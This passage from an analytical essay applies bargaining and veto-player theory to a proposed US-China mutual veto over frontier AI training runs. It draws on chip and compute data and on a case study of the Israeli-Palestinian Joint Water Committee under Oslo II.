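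The two-party case does have one advantage, which Buchanan and Tullock pointed out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Each party knows a failure will be partly its own fault and will cost it its whole share of the gain. With three parties, each is less responsible for the outcome and more reluctant to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock therefore thought two rational people would eventually reach an efficient deal, even if they wasted much effort on the way. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that this was too optimistic when each side has private information, because some worthwhile deals will then fail whatever procedure the parties use.

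Buchanan and Tullock also suggested breaking a large decision into small ones, so that there is less to bargain over in each. An applicant might ask for approval of the first tenth of a run, then the next. The approver would have more information at each stage, but would also get nine more chances to refuse after the applicant had already spent money. If the approver could demand more at each stage, the applicant might prefer a single decision at the start.

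An approver may itself consist of several decision-makers. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He compared national political systems and concluded that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their views grow further apart, and as the members of each group agree more closely among themselves.

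The number of vetoes matters less than how far apart the veto holders' positions are. Suppose the current ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and the United States would accept raising that limit to anything up to 10²⁷, while China would go no higher than 10²⁵. They can agree on any increase up to 10²⁵. Adding a third country that would accept up to 10²⁶ makes no difference, since its position lies between theirs. But a third country that wanted no increase would block every change.

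Extra vetoes can still make an individual run less likely to be approved. Under MIRI's draft, Washington, Beijing and the technical body could each stop an American run. If each independently approved 80% of applications, only 51% would pass. Agencies inside each government could add more vetoes. For example, the defense ministry may fear a loss of position that the trade ministry would accept in return for chips.

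In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis called the resulting resistance to change "policy stability." Whether this stability makes AI safer depends on the default outcome, because a deadlock can block runs or let them through.

### Does a rival mind falling behind even when it gains?

The example counts the approver's lost position as a loss of 4. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states also object to a gap for its own sake. Realists say a state must worry about relative gains because no higher authority can protect it from a stronger neighbor. It may therefore turn down a deal that makes it richer if its rival would gain more. Critics answer that most states mainly want to be better off, and that relative gains matter only where a state can use its lead to coerce or conquer others.

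To add this effect to the example, suppose each side values a deal at its own net gain, plus *k* times its lead over its rival or minus *k* times its shortfall. Both will then accept any payment between (5 + 13*k*)/(1 + 2*k*) and (8 + 13*k*)/(1 + 2*k*). That range is 5 to 8 when *k* is zero, as before, and narrows to between 6 and 7 when *k* is 1, meaning that the gap matters as much as the gain itself. A payment of 6.5 is acceptable however large *k* becomes, because it leaves each side 1.5 better off.

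Two sides that care about relative gains can therefore still agree if they can divide the benefit equally. But only a narrow range of divisions is acceptable to both, and they have to find it without knowing each other's true valuations. A package of mirror-image runs avoids this problem in theory, since each side gains 3, but in practice each government would have a reason to claim that the other's run was more valuable.

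Relative gains matter less when a state has many rivals, because turning down a beneficial deal with one may leave it behind several others. The United States and China have few close competitors at the frontier of AI, so they are closer to the two-party case, where concern about relative gains is strongest.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a related choice, in which two states decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does no worse than the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be the better choice for each state.

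They found that the incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly equal, because a small sprint can then decide the winner. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. In one part of their results, both states would prefer to pause together, but each races because it fears the other will. A veto that holds could help a lot here, since neither state would have to trust the other to stay paused.

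### Would a rival always do better by refusing?

An approver can sometimes gain more from a rival's run than it loses by letting the rival advance. Suppose the run would train a model that monitors other AI systems for dangerous behavior. Say it is worth 4 to the applicant and 3 to the approver, weakens the approver's position by 1, and carries expected accident losses of 0.5 for each. The approver gains 1.5 overall and should consent without any payment. But few frontier runs are likely to benefit a rival this much, and the approver would need confidence that the model was only for monitoring.

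For ordinary runs, reciprocity is the best answer to the skeptics. A rival that refuses approval avoids a loss of 5 today, but it may lose the 8 it would have gained from its own next run if the other side vetoes that run in return. Reciprocity works only when the rival has runs of its own to protect and expects the arrangement to last.

The accident risk that both sides share, which people also point to, is a weaker answer. Suppose one side refuses everything and the other withdraws. Both then train freely, and each run imposes an expected accident loss of *r* on each country. Each side gains 10 from its own run and 1 in spillovers, loses 4 in position, and bears the accident losses from both runs, for a net of 7 − 2*r*.

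If *r* is 2, as in the first example, each side gets 3 from a race, the same as from approving both runs, so joint approval achieves nothing unless it makes the runs safer or stops some bad ones. If racing makes both sides careless and *r* rises to 3, each gets only 1 from a race. That is worse than approving both runs but better than the zero they get when each blocks the other, so a side that kept getting refusals would have a reason to leave. If *r* is 4, each side loses 1 in a race. Leaving would then be worse than staying deadlocked, so a side could refuse everything without worrying that the other would leave. Fear of accidents can therefore keep both sides in the arrangement even if they approve no runs.

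The 2026 models mostly deal with this earlier choice of whether to hold back at all. Fudenberg and Koh showed how the answer changes with risk. In one of their examples, a company's own progress raises its profits at twice the rate that its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. If the disaster rate, adjusted for the way danger builds up during a race, is below 0.5, two companies level with each other at the safety threshold won't stay there. If it is above 1, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

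Between those values, both racing and restraint are possible, and both companies would prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh illustrated the difficulty of restraint using a company with a small lead. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing, its expected profits are 0.3396 for each unit it earned at the start, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. Patience and faster safety research make restraint easier to sustain, but a long delay before companies can see each other's new models makes it harder when the risk is moderate.

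In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), one country proposes a monitored pause and another accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. With Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect and 1.0 from a race. The difference of 1.5 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe (0.9) and saved development costs (0.6). A country won't agree to a pause if its share of the monitoring costs exceeds 1.5. In the simpler two-bloc model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is also more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe.

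In Gan's model, a country that secretly advances while the other waits gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody catches it in time, which is why the pause needs monitoring. Racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have accepted the agreement, so signing isn't enough to ensure restraint. Gan assumed how much each country values survival and strategic control, because no evidence exists to estimate it. The game covers a complete pause in making AI more capable, so it can suggest when two countries would sign an agreement, but not which training runs they would later approve.

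The skeptics are most likely to be right about a run that both sides expect to settle the competition. In a series of turns with a known end, the last approver refuses because it can get nothing in return for consenting. The approver before it expects that refusal and so refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. A run that might give one side an overwhelming lead could have this effect even if nobody had set an end date.

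The applicant could promise to share the benefits afterwards, but by then it might be strong enough to break its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a state might reassure a rival before gaining such a lead, for example by limiting its own future options or by making sacrifices up front to show that it is sincere. If the approver doubted those signals, it would have to weigh its whole future position against a promise it could no longer enforce.

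## How does unequal power change what a veto is worth?

In the earlier example, a run that would bring the applicant 8 and cost the approver 5 could go ahead for any payment between 5 and 8, assuming a refusal would stop the run. If the applicant can train anyway, it will pay much less for consent, so two governments with the same written right to refuse may get very different amounts for giving it up.

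### What consent costs when the applicant could defy a refusal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two bargainers divide a gain. Each gets what it would have in the default outcome, plus half of what the agreement adds. If a refusal holds, the default is zero for both. The run adds 8 − 5 = 3, so each side should end up with 1.5. The applicant therefore pays 6.5.

Suppose instead that the applicant can ignore a refusal but would lose 2 by doing so, perhaps through sanctions or lost trade. It would go ahead, because it would still gain 6, compared with nothing if it complied. The default is now +6 for the applicant and −5 for the approver, a total of 1. Agreement still yields a total of 3, which is 2 more than the default, because it avoids the loss from the dispute. Splitting that 2 equally leaves the applicant with 7 and the approver with −4, so the applicant pays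 just 1 for consent.

The approver loses 5 from the run in both cases. Without a veto, the approver would receive nothing in return, so the veto is worth whatever payment it can get for its consent. That payment is 6.5 if a refusal stops the run, and 1 if the applicant can defy the refusal at a loss of 2.

The even split has some justification beyond fairness. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two models in which bargainers take turns making offers. In one, they settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might collapse. As the impatience or the risk of collapse becomes very small, both models approach Nash's rule, provided the analyst has chosen the right default. But the split is even only if the bargainers are equally patient, and an approver that loses little by waiting could push the price from 6.5 towards 8. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction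 to Bargaining Theory*, explained that the side more averse to risk also gets less of the gain.

There is also a dispute about how to count the option of defying a veto. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, distinguished alternatives that end the bargaining from those a party can enjoy while it continues. A woman selling her house can live in it while she haggles, which economists call an inside option. An offer from another buyer is an outside option in the narrower sense, because taking it ends the talks. It matters only if it beats what she would have got anyway, in which case the first buyer has to match it but has no reason to pay more.

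By this reasoning, the applicant in the second example must get 6, because it could get that much by defying the refusal. The approver can keep the rest, so it gets 2 for its consent instead of 1. Wickelgren cited experiments with students at the London School of Economics in which this rule predicted the results much better than the even split did.

| Cost to the applicant of defying a refusal | Price of consent if the two split the gain over defiance | Price if the approver only has to match defiance |
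|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 (the applicant would not defy) | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The matching rule seems right for a single run, because nothing is left to approve once the applicant has finished it. A government that trained run after run without consent while talks continued would have something closer to an inside option, so the lower prices would apply. The veto becomes worthless in both columns as the cost of defiance approaches zero.

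Mutual vetoes can leave a weaker party much worse off than no agreement would. Suppose each side has one run, worth the usual 8 to the side training and −5 to the other. The stronger side would lose 2 by defying a refusal, and the weaker side can't defy one. Under the matching rule, the stronger side pays 2 for consent and the weaker side pays 6.5. After both runs, the stronger side is 7.5 ahead and the weaker side is 1.5 behind. If they had signed nothing and both trained freely, each would have gained 3.

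A weaker side that could otherwise train freely should therefore turn down this arrangement, even though its veto is formally equal. But if its rival already controls something it needs, the weaker side is giving up 6.5 in some form anyway and getting nothing for the rival's run, which leaves it 3.5 behind. A veto worth 2 would then be a small improvement. In the best-known real case of equal vetoes under such dependence, a joint water committee gave Israelis and Palestinians formally equal vetoes in 1995.

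### When approving one run weakens the next veto

A successful training run may make its owner stronger, and a stronger applicant loses less by ignoring later refusals. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that an applicant would lose the same amount through defiance on every run.

Political scientists have studied this problem in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was private information, the same difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed in trade. Another was the problem of commitment. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, its rival may then fight while it still can because it fears the terms it would have to accept in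 peacetime once the balance has shifted, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

Fearon's example of a dangerous concession is the group of tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin demanded from Finland in 1939. Stalin seems to have thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon was cautious about how much this explains, but the islands were worth little to Finland compared with the further demands that giving them up might invite.

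A training run can be a concession of this kind. Suppose the approver has 10 at stake in later runs that it might want to stop. It currently thinks there is a 20% chance that the applicant would defy a veto, so its expected loss is 2. The new model would raise that chance to 60%, for example by helping the applicant design chips it now has to import, and the expected loss would rise to 6. The first calculation left out this increase of 4, so the approver's total harm from approval is 9.

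The applicant gains 8 from the run. Even if it handed over all 8 today, the approver would still be 1 short of breaking even. The applicant could promise to pay the remainder later, but by then the run would have made it strong enough to break its word. The approver therefore blocks the run, even though the two together would be about 3 better off with it, because the applicant gains the leverage that the approver loses.

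Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind Fearon's cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure on their own. In the example, the shift of 4 exceeds the run's surplus of 3. With the same 10 at stake, a run that raised the chance of defiance from 20% to 50% would produce a shift of 3, which is the limit.

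In Powell's model of war, if fighting destroys a tenth of what the two states are fighting over and both are patient, bargaining fails once the rival's chance of winning is due to rise by a little over 11 percentage points. Refusing a training run sacrifices only the gain from that run, so if the gain is small, even a modest shift in power is reason enough to refuse the run.

There are a few ways around the problem, but each has a drawback for someone. One is to move in small steps. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which states never fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but do fight when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it all at once. A series of modest training runs might therefore win approval where one large run wouldn't. This does little for the approver, though, because in that model the growing state keeps asking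 for just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting, and so takes the whole benefit of avoiding war.

The applicant could also share the source of its new strength. Fearon pointed to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The applicant could similarly give the approver a copy of the finished model. That would limit the shift in power, but the applicant would give up most of the lead it wanted from the model.

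The approver also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself now to resist any later defiance, even if doing so caused it great harm, the applicant would have less to gain from becoming stronger, and the approver could approve the run without taking too great a risk. But governments struggle to make such threats believable.

### Who could train without whom

How much these problems matter for Washington and Beijing depends on how easily each could ignore the other. The gap between their AI models is fairly small. Chinese laboratories have been about six months behind for some time, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the gap at 6.5 months. It may soon grow, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under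 threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Heffernan cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training as China, which on its own would imply a lead of about thirteen months. Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. They are unlikely to close the compute gap by spending. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion.

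China's main weakness is making chips. It is at least ten years behind in producing the best ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Epoch AI expects a smaller gap in performance, with Huawei's chips trailing Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, as Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. China also has trouble making enough chips. About 26% of those that SMIC, its main manufacturer, makes with its 7-nanometre technology are usable, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

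China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Heffernan believes energy will decide the contest, but probably not soon, since he estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Spare power does not help a laboratory that can't get enough chips, although it does let Huawei link more of its weaker chips together.

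The United States has some control over China's chip supply, which is a separate advantage from having better models. The Institute for Progress estimated that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power came from renting chips in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips. Washington is trying to close both routes. Its rule of 16 November stops data centres abroad from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Within days, Tencent said its next model could take longer to develop, and bankers had stopped work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

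The US government also controls some legal chip sales to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 case by case. Officials can therefore tighten or relax supply without a treaty.

The control has not kept all restricted chips out of China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up there. The largest Chinese companies are also thought to have stockpiles, and DeepSeek has been training its next main model on Huawei chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But this is a forecast of market share, so China could reach 90% and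 still have too few chips.

If the United States refused to approve a Chinese laboratory's run, the laboratory could therefore still train, but probably on a smaller scale or more slowly, and Washington could make its next run harder too. If China refused an American laboratory's run, the laboratory would mainly have to worry about retaliation from Beijing. In the terms of the example, defying a veto would do little harm to the American side and a lot to the Chinese side. No source gives reliable figures for the harm to either side.

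This difference depends on who controls the chips, not only on who has the better models. If a Chinese laboratory caught up using rented Nvidia chips, Washington could still slow the laboratory's next run. If China instead made all the chips it needed but stayed six months behind, the United States would keep its lead but lose most of its power to enforce a refusal. Beijing is working towards the second situation. It has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times, and is telling companies to use domestic chips. These measures slow Chinese laboratories now but make them harder to stop later.

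It also makes bargaining over consent harder. China might approve an American run in exchange for chip licences, but these are worth less to a government that is turning away chips already licensed for sale. While Chinese laboratories can learn from American models through distillation, an American run does less damage to China's position, so China should accept less in return. American companies are now trying to stop distillation. If they succeed, each new American model will set China back further, and Beijing will have a better reason to refuse.

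### Reasons for the leader to agree, and for the follower to refuse

The United States has less reason than China to grant a veto. A signed agreement would give China a formal right it doesn't have now, and would probably make it harder for the United States to go ahead over China's objection.

Some Americans reject any exchange of restraint. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should share testing methods and then act in parallel, without either making its restraint conditional on the other's. They would keep export controls out of the talks, and they oppose trading better chips for Chinese limits on open models. Joint approval makes each side's restraint entirely conditional on the other's, which is close to the opposite of what they want. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,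 is more open to a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favouring agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible.

McGuire's combination makes sense if the lead won't last. The terms each side can get depend on what it could do without a deal. China probably depends more on foreign chips now than it will in 2028, so Washington might get stricter inspections today than it could then. But the commitment problem applies to the United States too. China would have signed while it was weak, and once it had its own chips, it could demand new terms or leave. The agreement would survive that change only if China still preferred it to racing, perhaps because it had come to fear an accident.

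It is also unclear which side would gain from waiting. The new controls may widen the gap over the next year. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he and his colleagues would rather see the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". If Washington expects to be stronger in one year and Beijing in five, both have a reason to delay negotiations.

Even a weak veto would be worth something to China, which currently has no chance to object before an American run that harms its position and gets no compensation afterward. But a deadlock could leave China permanently in second place. If each government blocked the other's runs, both would keep their existing models, and the American ones are better. Chinese laboratories could no longer hope to close a lag of six months by training. Washington would have the strongest motive to refuse the runs that would let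 China catch up.

The agreement could avoid this by requiring consent only for runs larger than the biggest either side had already completed. China could then catch up without needing consent. The United States would have to accept losing its lead in models, although it could still slow China's progress through chip controls unless the agreement limited those too.

Chinese officials have already objected to restrictions much milder than a veto over training runs. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander expected Beijing to see even pressure over open models as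 a hidden attempt to hold back its companies, which an American veto over Chinese training runs would do openly.

Xiao Qian, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports cooperation and criticises both governments. She wrote that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing hasn't said publicly what it wants from the talks. She asked both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of dialogue. Washington issued its November rule eleven days before the date set for the next round. Her proposals include common testing methods and incident reporting, but no limits on training.

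Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for American export controls, defended selling H200 chips to China under controlled conditions by saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An administration that justifies concessions as good for the United States would find it hard to defend a Chinese veto to Americans. Powell showed that a ruling group may choose conflict over a settlement that would benefit its country, if conflict improves its chances of staying in power. Muthoo noted that governments sometimes stir up public opinion before trade talks so they can say they have no room to compromise. If Washington and Beijing both did that over AI, they could reject a bargain that each would privately have accepted.

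## What happened when unequal parties gave each other a veto over water?

In September 1995 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation signed the Oslo II agreement, which gave each side a veto over the other's water projects in the West Bank. The two sides were much less equal in power than Washington and Beijing are. Israel had occupied the territory since 1967 and controlled its water. The Palestinian Authority was a year old, relied on foreign donors, and governed towns that were badly short of water.

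The two sides exercised their vetoes through a Joint Water Committee. It was due to end in 1999, by which time they expected to have a final settlement, but they never reached one and the committee stayed in place. It received more than 700 applications in its first thirteen years, enough to compare how the same formal right worked for each side.

### What needed both signatures

The two water authorities send equal numbers of delegates to the committee, and a project needs the consent of both (Al-Monitor, 2017). Article 40 of the agreement's civil annex applied this rule to new wells, increases in pumping, and the building or altering of water and sewage systems, whichever side was doing the work. Each side could keep running its existing systems. The committee needed consensus even to set its agenda. Applications went to technical subcommittees and then to the full committee for approval,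 so a project could stall at either level.

Article 40 didn't specify how small a project had to be to be exempt from this procedure. Once the committee began work, any pipe more than five centimetres wide or 200 metres long needed approval, according to *A Breakthrough at Long Last?* by Frings and Lutz, two staff members of a German political foundation. Israel's military administration had used the same limits before 1995, when it issued the permits alone.

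Article 40 also set no deadline for answering applications. The same annex gave another joint committee one month to meet Palestinian requests for radio frequencies, but that deadline may not have helped much, since a Palestinian 3G phone network was announced only about twenty years later.

If the committee couldn't agree, each side kept the water it was already using, which favoured Israel. By the agreement's estimate, 679 million cubic metres entered the ground through the West Bank each year, and Palestinians could keep pumping the 118 million they already took, about 17%. The agreement put their future needs at another 70 to 80 million, but most of that had to come from new wells, which Israel could block. Even projects accepted in principle in the agreement needed the committee to approve their technical details. A deadlock over training runs would similarly leave each side with the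 models it already had.

### Who got approval, and how long it took

Jan Selby, an international relations scholar at the University of Sussex, went through the committee's minutes and published the results in the journal *Water Alternatives*. Selby (2013), in *Cooperation, Domination and Colonisation*, found large differences between the two sides' applications from 1995 to 2008:

| | Israeli applications | Palestinian applications |
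|---|---|---|
| Number submitted | 135 | 602 |
| Wells approved | All | 30–66% |
| Supply projects approved | All | 50–80% (estimate) |
| Average wait | About two months | Over eleven months |

Selby had the minutes of only 142 of the committee's 176 meetings, as the journalist Amira Hass (2013) reported, so about a fifth were missing. No complete statistics exist for the Palestinian applications. Frings and Lutz count 188 applications to drill, extend or repair Palestinian wells. With an approval rate of 30–66%, the number approved could be anywhere from 56 to 124. Even the higher figure would mean that about a third of the applications failed. The committee rejected only one of the 135 Israeli applications, and by elimination that one was for neither a well nor a supply project.

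Selby's approval rates for Palestinian projects also include decisions made outside the committee. In Area C, the 60% of the West Bank under full Israeli control, a Palestinian project needed a separate planning permit from Israel's Civil Administration, a branch of the army. The committee approved eight wells in 2001, for example, but the Civil Administration didn't consent until 2009, and then only in part. The rates therefore overstate how often the Israeli delegates refused, but they are still a fair measure of how likely a Palestinian applicant was to be allowed to build.

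Another difficulty is that the two sides asked for different things. Israeli settlements get most of their water from Israel's national network, so a new pipe to a settlement usually drew little or no extra water from the West Bank's wells. A new Palestinian well did draw more, and Israeli officials could object to it in good faith on hydrological grounds. This might explain some of the gap for wells, but it does less to explain why proposals for Palestinian pipes and storage tanks fared worse than Israeli ones.

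Long waits would probably do more harm to AI developers than to water authorities. Epoch AI found that training compute grew fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow about 1.3-fold during a two-month wait and 4.4-fold during an eleven-month wait. Growth would be slower if every large run needed a rival's consent, but a laboratory that regularly waited eleven months would still fall far behind one that waited two, even if both eventually got every approval.

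### One approval in exchange for another

At first, most people took Article 40 to be about Palestinian water needs. In 1997, according to openDemocracy's *Renewing cooperation on water*, Israel began approving Palestinian projects only if the Palestinians approved water projects for Israeli settlements at the same time. The settlements are illegal under international law and stand on land the Palestinians want for a state. But many Palestinian towns and villages had severe water shortages, and their representatives soon gave in.

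Between 1998 and 2010 the Palestinian Water Authority approved in writing every large settlement project that Israel submitted, more than 100 in all. Yasser Arafat and his successor as president, Mahmoud Abbas, knew about the policy.

This was a package deal, like the paired training runs in the bargaining example, and it got projects approved. But the two sides in that example had equally strong reasons to agree, whereas here one side needed drinking water and the other could usually wait.

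Israel could often build without Palestinian approval. Frings and Lutz suggest that it wanted approval anyway, partly because each approval could later look like Palestinian recognition of the settlements. The Palestinian veto therefore had some value, and the Palestinians exchanged it for pipes and wells. An American laboratory that could train without China's consent might similarly offer something for that consent, perhaps to avoid retaliation or to reassure other governments that the run was safe.

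### Why the same veto was worth less to the Palestinians

The committee's authority stopped at the edge of the West Bank. The Mountain Aquifer, the main underground source the two sides share there, extends beneath Israel, and most of the Israeli pumping stations above it are in Israel. Israel could object to a Palestinian well in Jenin, but Palestinians couldn't object to an Israeli well a few kilometres away that drew on the same water. Rain over the West Bank supplies most of the aquifer's water, but Palestinians used only 14% of what was taken from it in 2015, according to Frings and Lutz.

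An agreement on training runs would have the same weakness if it covered only data centres in the United States and China, or if it exempted military models. Since Washington's November rule restricts Chinese computing abroad, exempting data centres in other countries would now mainly help American companies.

Israel's control of permits in Area C gave it a second veto. Palestinian pipelines and treatment plants often had to go there because the areas under Palestinian civil control are crowded. A project could win the committee's approval and still fail at the Civil Administration, as the wells from 2001 did. Palestinians had no equivalent power over an Israeli project.

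Export controls could do the same to a Chinese laboratory if Washington approved its run under the joint agreement but refused a licence for the chips, or for renting them abroad. The laboratory would have formal consent but be unable to carry out the run. Negotiators could require each government to issue any licences needed for a run it had approved. Washington would probably resist this, because its licences are more useful to it outside the agreement.

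Israel also often built in Area C without waiting for the committee, while its authorities consistently stopped unauthorised Palestinian construction there. Article 40 had provided for joint enforcement by at least five teams, each with two or more people from each side, travelling in separate vehicles. In practice, only Israel had the soldiers and police to enforce its reading of the rules.

Palestinians also had a limited outside option. Israel says they drilled numerous unapproved wells, which produced about ten million cubic metres of water in 2009. That would be roughly a tenth of what Palestinian authorities say they pumped from the West Bank in later years. Israel's outside option was still much better, which in the bargaining model reduces what it has to concede to get Palestinian consent. For training runs, the advantage would go to whichever side had enough chips of its own and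 could better withstand the other's retaliation.

The fourth difference was that foreign donors effectively enforced Israel's veto, while no outsider had comparable power over Israeli projects. Donors paid for much of the Palestinian water system and would generally fund large projects only if Israel had issued the permits. The German government, for example, started work in Area C only after Israeli approval. Donors may have seen this as prudence, since Israel could stop or demolish an unauthorised project.

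The European Union and a few of its members decided to go ahead with EU-funded work in Area C if the Civil Administration hadn't objected within eighteen months of receiving a master plan. Israel could still refuse, but it could no longer block those projects just by failing to answer. It was unclear whether the EU would extend this rule to large water projects.

Banks, chip suppliers and cloud companies could have the same role in training runs that donors had in water projects. Bankers acted in a similar way when they stopped work on the Malaysian data-centre loan after the November rule. If these companies obeyed an American refusal but ignored a Chinese one, only the American veto would be effective. An agreement could require both governments to enforce each other's refusals on companies in their own territory, but each would then have to punish its own firms on a rival's behalf.

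### Did the two sides cooperate?

Selby asked whether some dealings between governments are too unequal to be called cooperation, and concluded that the Joint Water Committee was a case of domination. In his terms, "policy coordination" means that governments align what they do. It becomes cooperation if both also adjust their policies and both gain. He calls it domination if there is neither mutual adjustment nor joint gain.

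The evidence for Selby's conclusion is strongest on adjustment. The Palestinians approved settlement projects that they had good reason to oppose, while Israel kept its existing water and got nearly everything it applied for. In a University of Sussex release, *Researcher uncovers hidden facts of Israeli-Palestinian water politics* (2013), Selby said that Israel had exploited Palestinian desperation for water. He also blamed the Palestinian Authority for not contesting Israel's tactics more forcefully, and the donors for tolerating or taking part in activity that broke international law and their own policies.

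Other scholars view the committee more favourably, including the Israeli geographer Eran Feitelson, and David Katz and Itay Fischhendler, who have studied how negotiators link issues. Their view is reasonable. The two delegations met 176 times in thirteen years, about once every four weeks, in a period that included the second Palestinian uprising. They approved many projects for both peoples. Linking projects is also a normal way for governments to reach agreement when neither would approve the other's project alone.

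The two sides also disagree about how much water the arrangement delivered. In slides that argue Israel's case, Koren (2011) says Israel made over 70 million cubic metres a year available to the Palestinians, on top of the 118 million they already used. That was about three times the 23.6 million Israel had agreed to. Palestinian authorities say the amount they pumped themselves fell to 87 million in 2011 and was still only 106.9 million in 2013. Both accounts could be right if Palestinians were buying more water from Israel and pumping less of their own, which would have given them more water but also made them more dependent on Israel.

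Whether the committee produced joint gains depends on the comparison. Palestinians did better while it was approving projects than in the later years when it approved nothing. They probably also had slightly more influence than before 1995, when Israel alone issued permits. Selby's critics can cite both comparisons. But Palestinians did much worse than they would have with control over the water beneath their own towns, which supports Selby.

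The Palestinians had little to lose by joining the committee, because Israel already controlled their water. A weaker government that can still act alone, as China can with training runs, would have more to lose, so the committee's record is a stronger warning for it than it was for the Palestinians.

### Refusal, and the bargain that ended it

In 2010 Shaddad Attili, the head of the Palestinian Water Authority, decided to stop approving settlement projects. Israel then refused to approve Palestinian ones. According to openDemocracy, the committee stopped meeting altogether, but Frings and Lutz say that it and its subcommittees still met occasionally, mainly in emergencies, to discuss projects they had already approved. In both accounts, the normal approval process had stopped.

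Each side blamed the other. Israel said the Palestinians were boycotting the meetings, and the Palestinians said they wouldn't sit on a committee that handled water for settlements. It is unclear how many settlement projects went ahead in those years, although Israel had often built in Area C without approval before then. By January 2017 the Palestinians had 97 projects waiting, most of them already funded. Israel also denied water infrastructure to Rawabi, a new Palestinian town that private investors were building.

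The refusal had formally worked, because Israel no longer had Palestinian consent for its settlement projects. But it also halted new approvals for Palestinian projects, and the Palestinians needed those approvals far more.

Mazen Ghoneim became head of the Palestinian Water Authority in 2014 and started negotiations with Israel, which led to a one-page agreement on 15 January 2017. Wells, and any other increase in pumping, still need the committee's approval, but most pipelines and storage tanks no longer do. Dib Abdel Ghafour, a Palestinian water official, told Rasgon, Lazaroff and Udasin (2017) of The Jerusalem Post that his side would now only have to inform the committee about projects inside Palestinian villages in Area C, but would still need its approval for projects that crossed other parts of Area C. The agreement thus replaced consent with notification for much of the ordinary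 work, although projects in Area C still needed a permit from the Civil Administration.

Ghafour also said there would be no more discussion of the settlements. This ended both the awkward trade of approvals and the Palestinians' right to object. The openDemocracy article, whose author had seen the text before its release, argues that Israel could now lay as many pipes to settlements as it liked. The Palestinians had given up the only provision in the Oslo agreements that let them veto part of the settlement programme.

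Frings and Lutz go further. The text names only the Palestinian Water Authority as an applicant, so they think Israeli projects of any kind would probably no longer come before the committee. If they are right, the mutual veto had become a licensing system in which the Palestinians always applied and Israel always decided. The United States and China could end a deadlock over training runs in a similar way, by exempting whatever they argued about most. This might look like a compromise but remove the weaker side's only useful veto.

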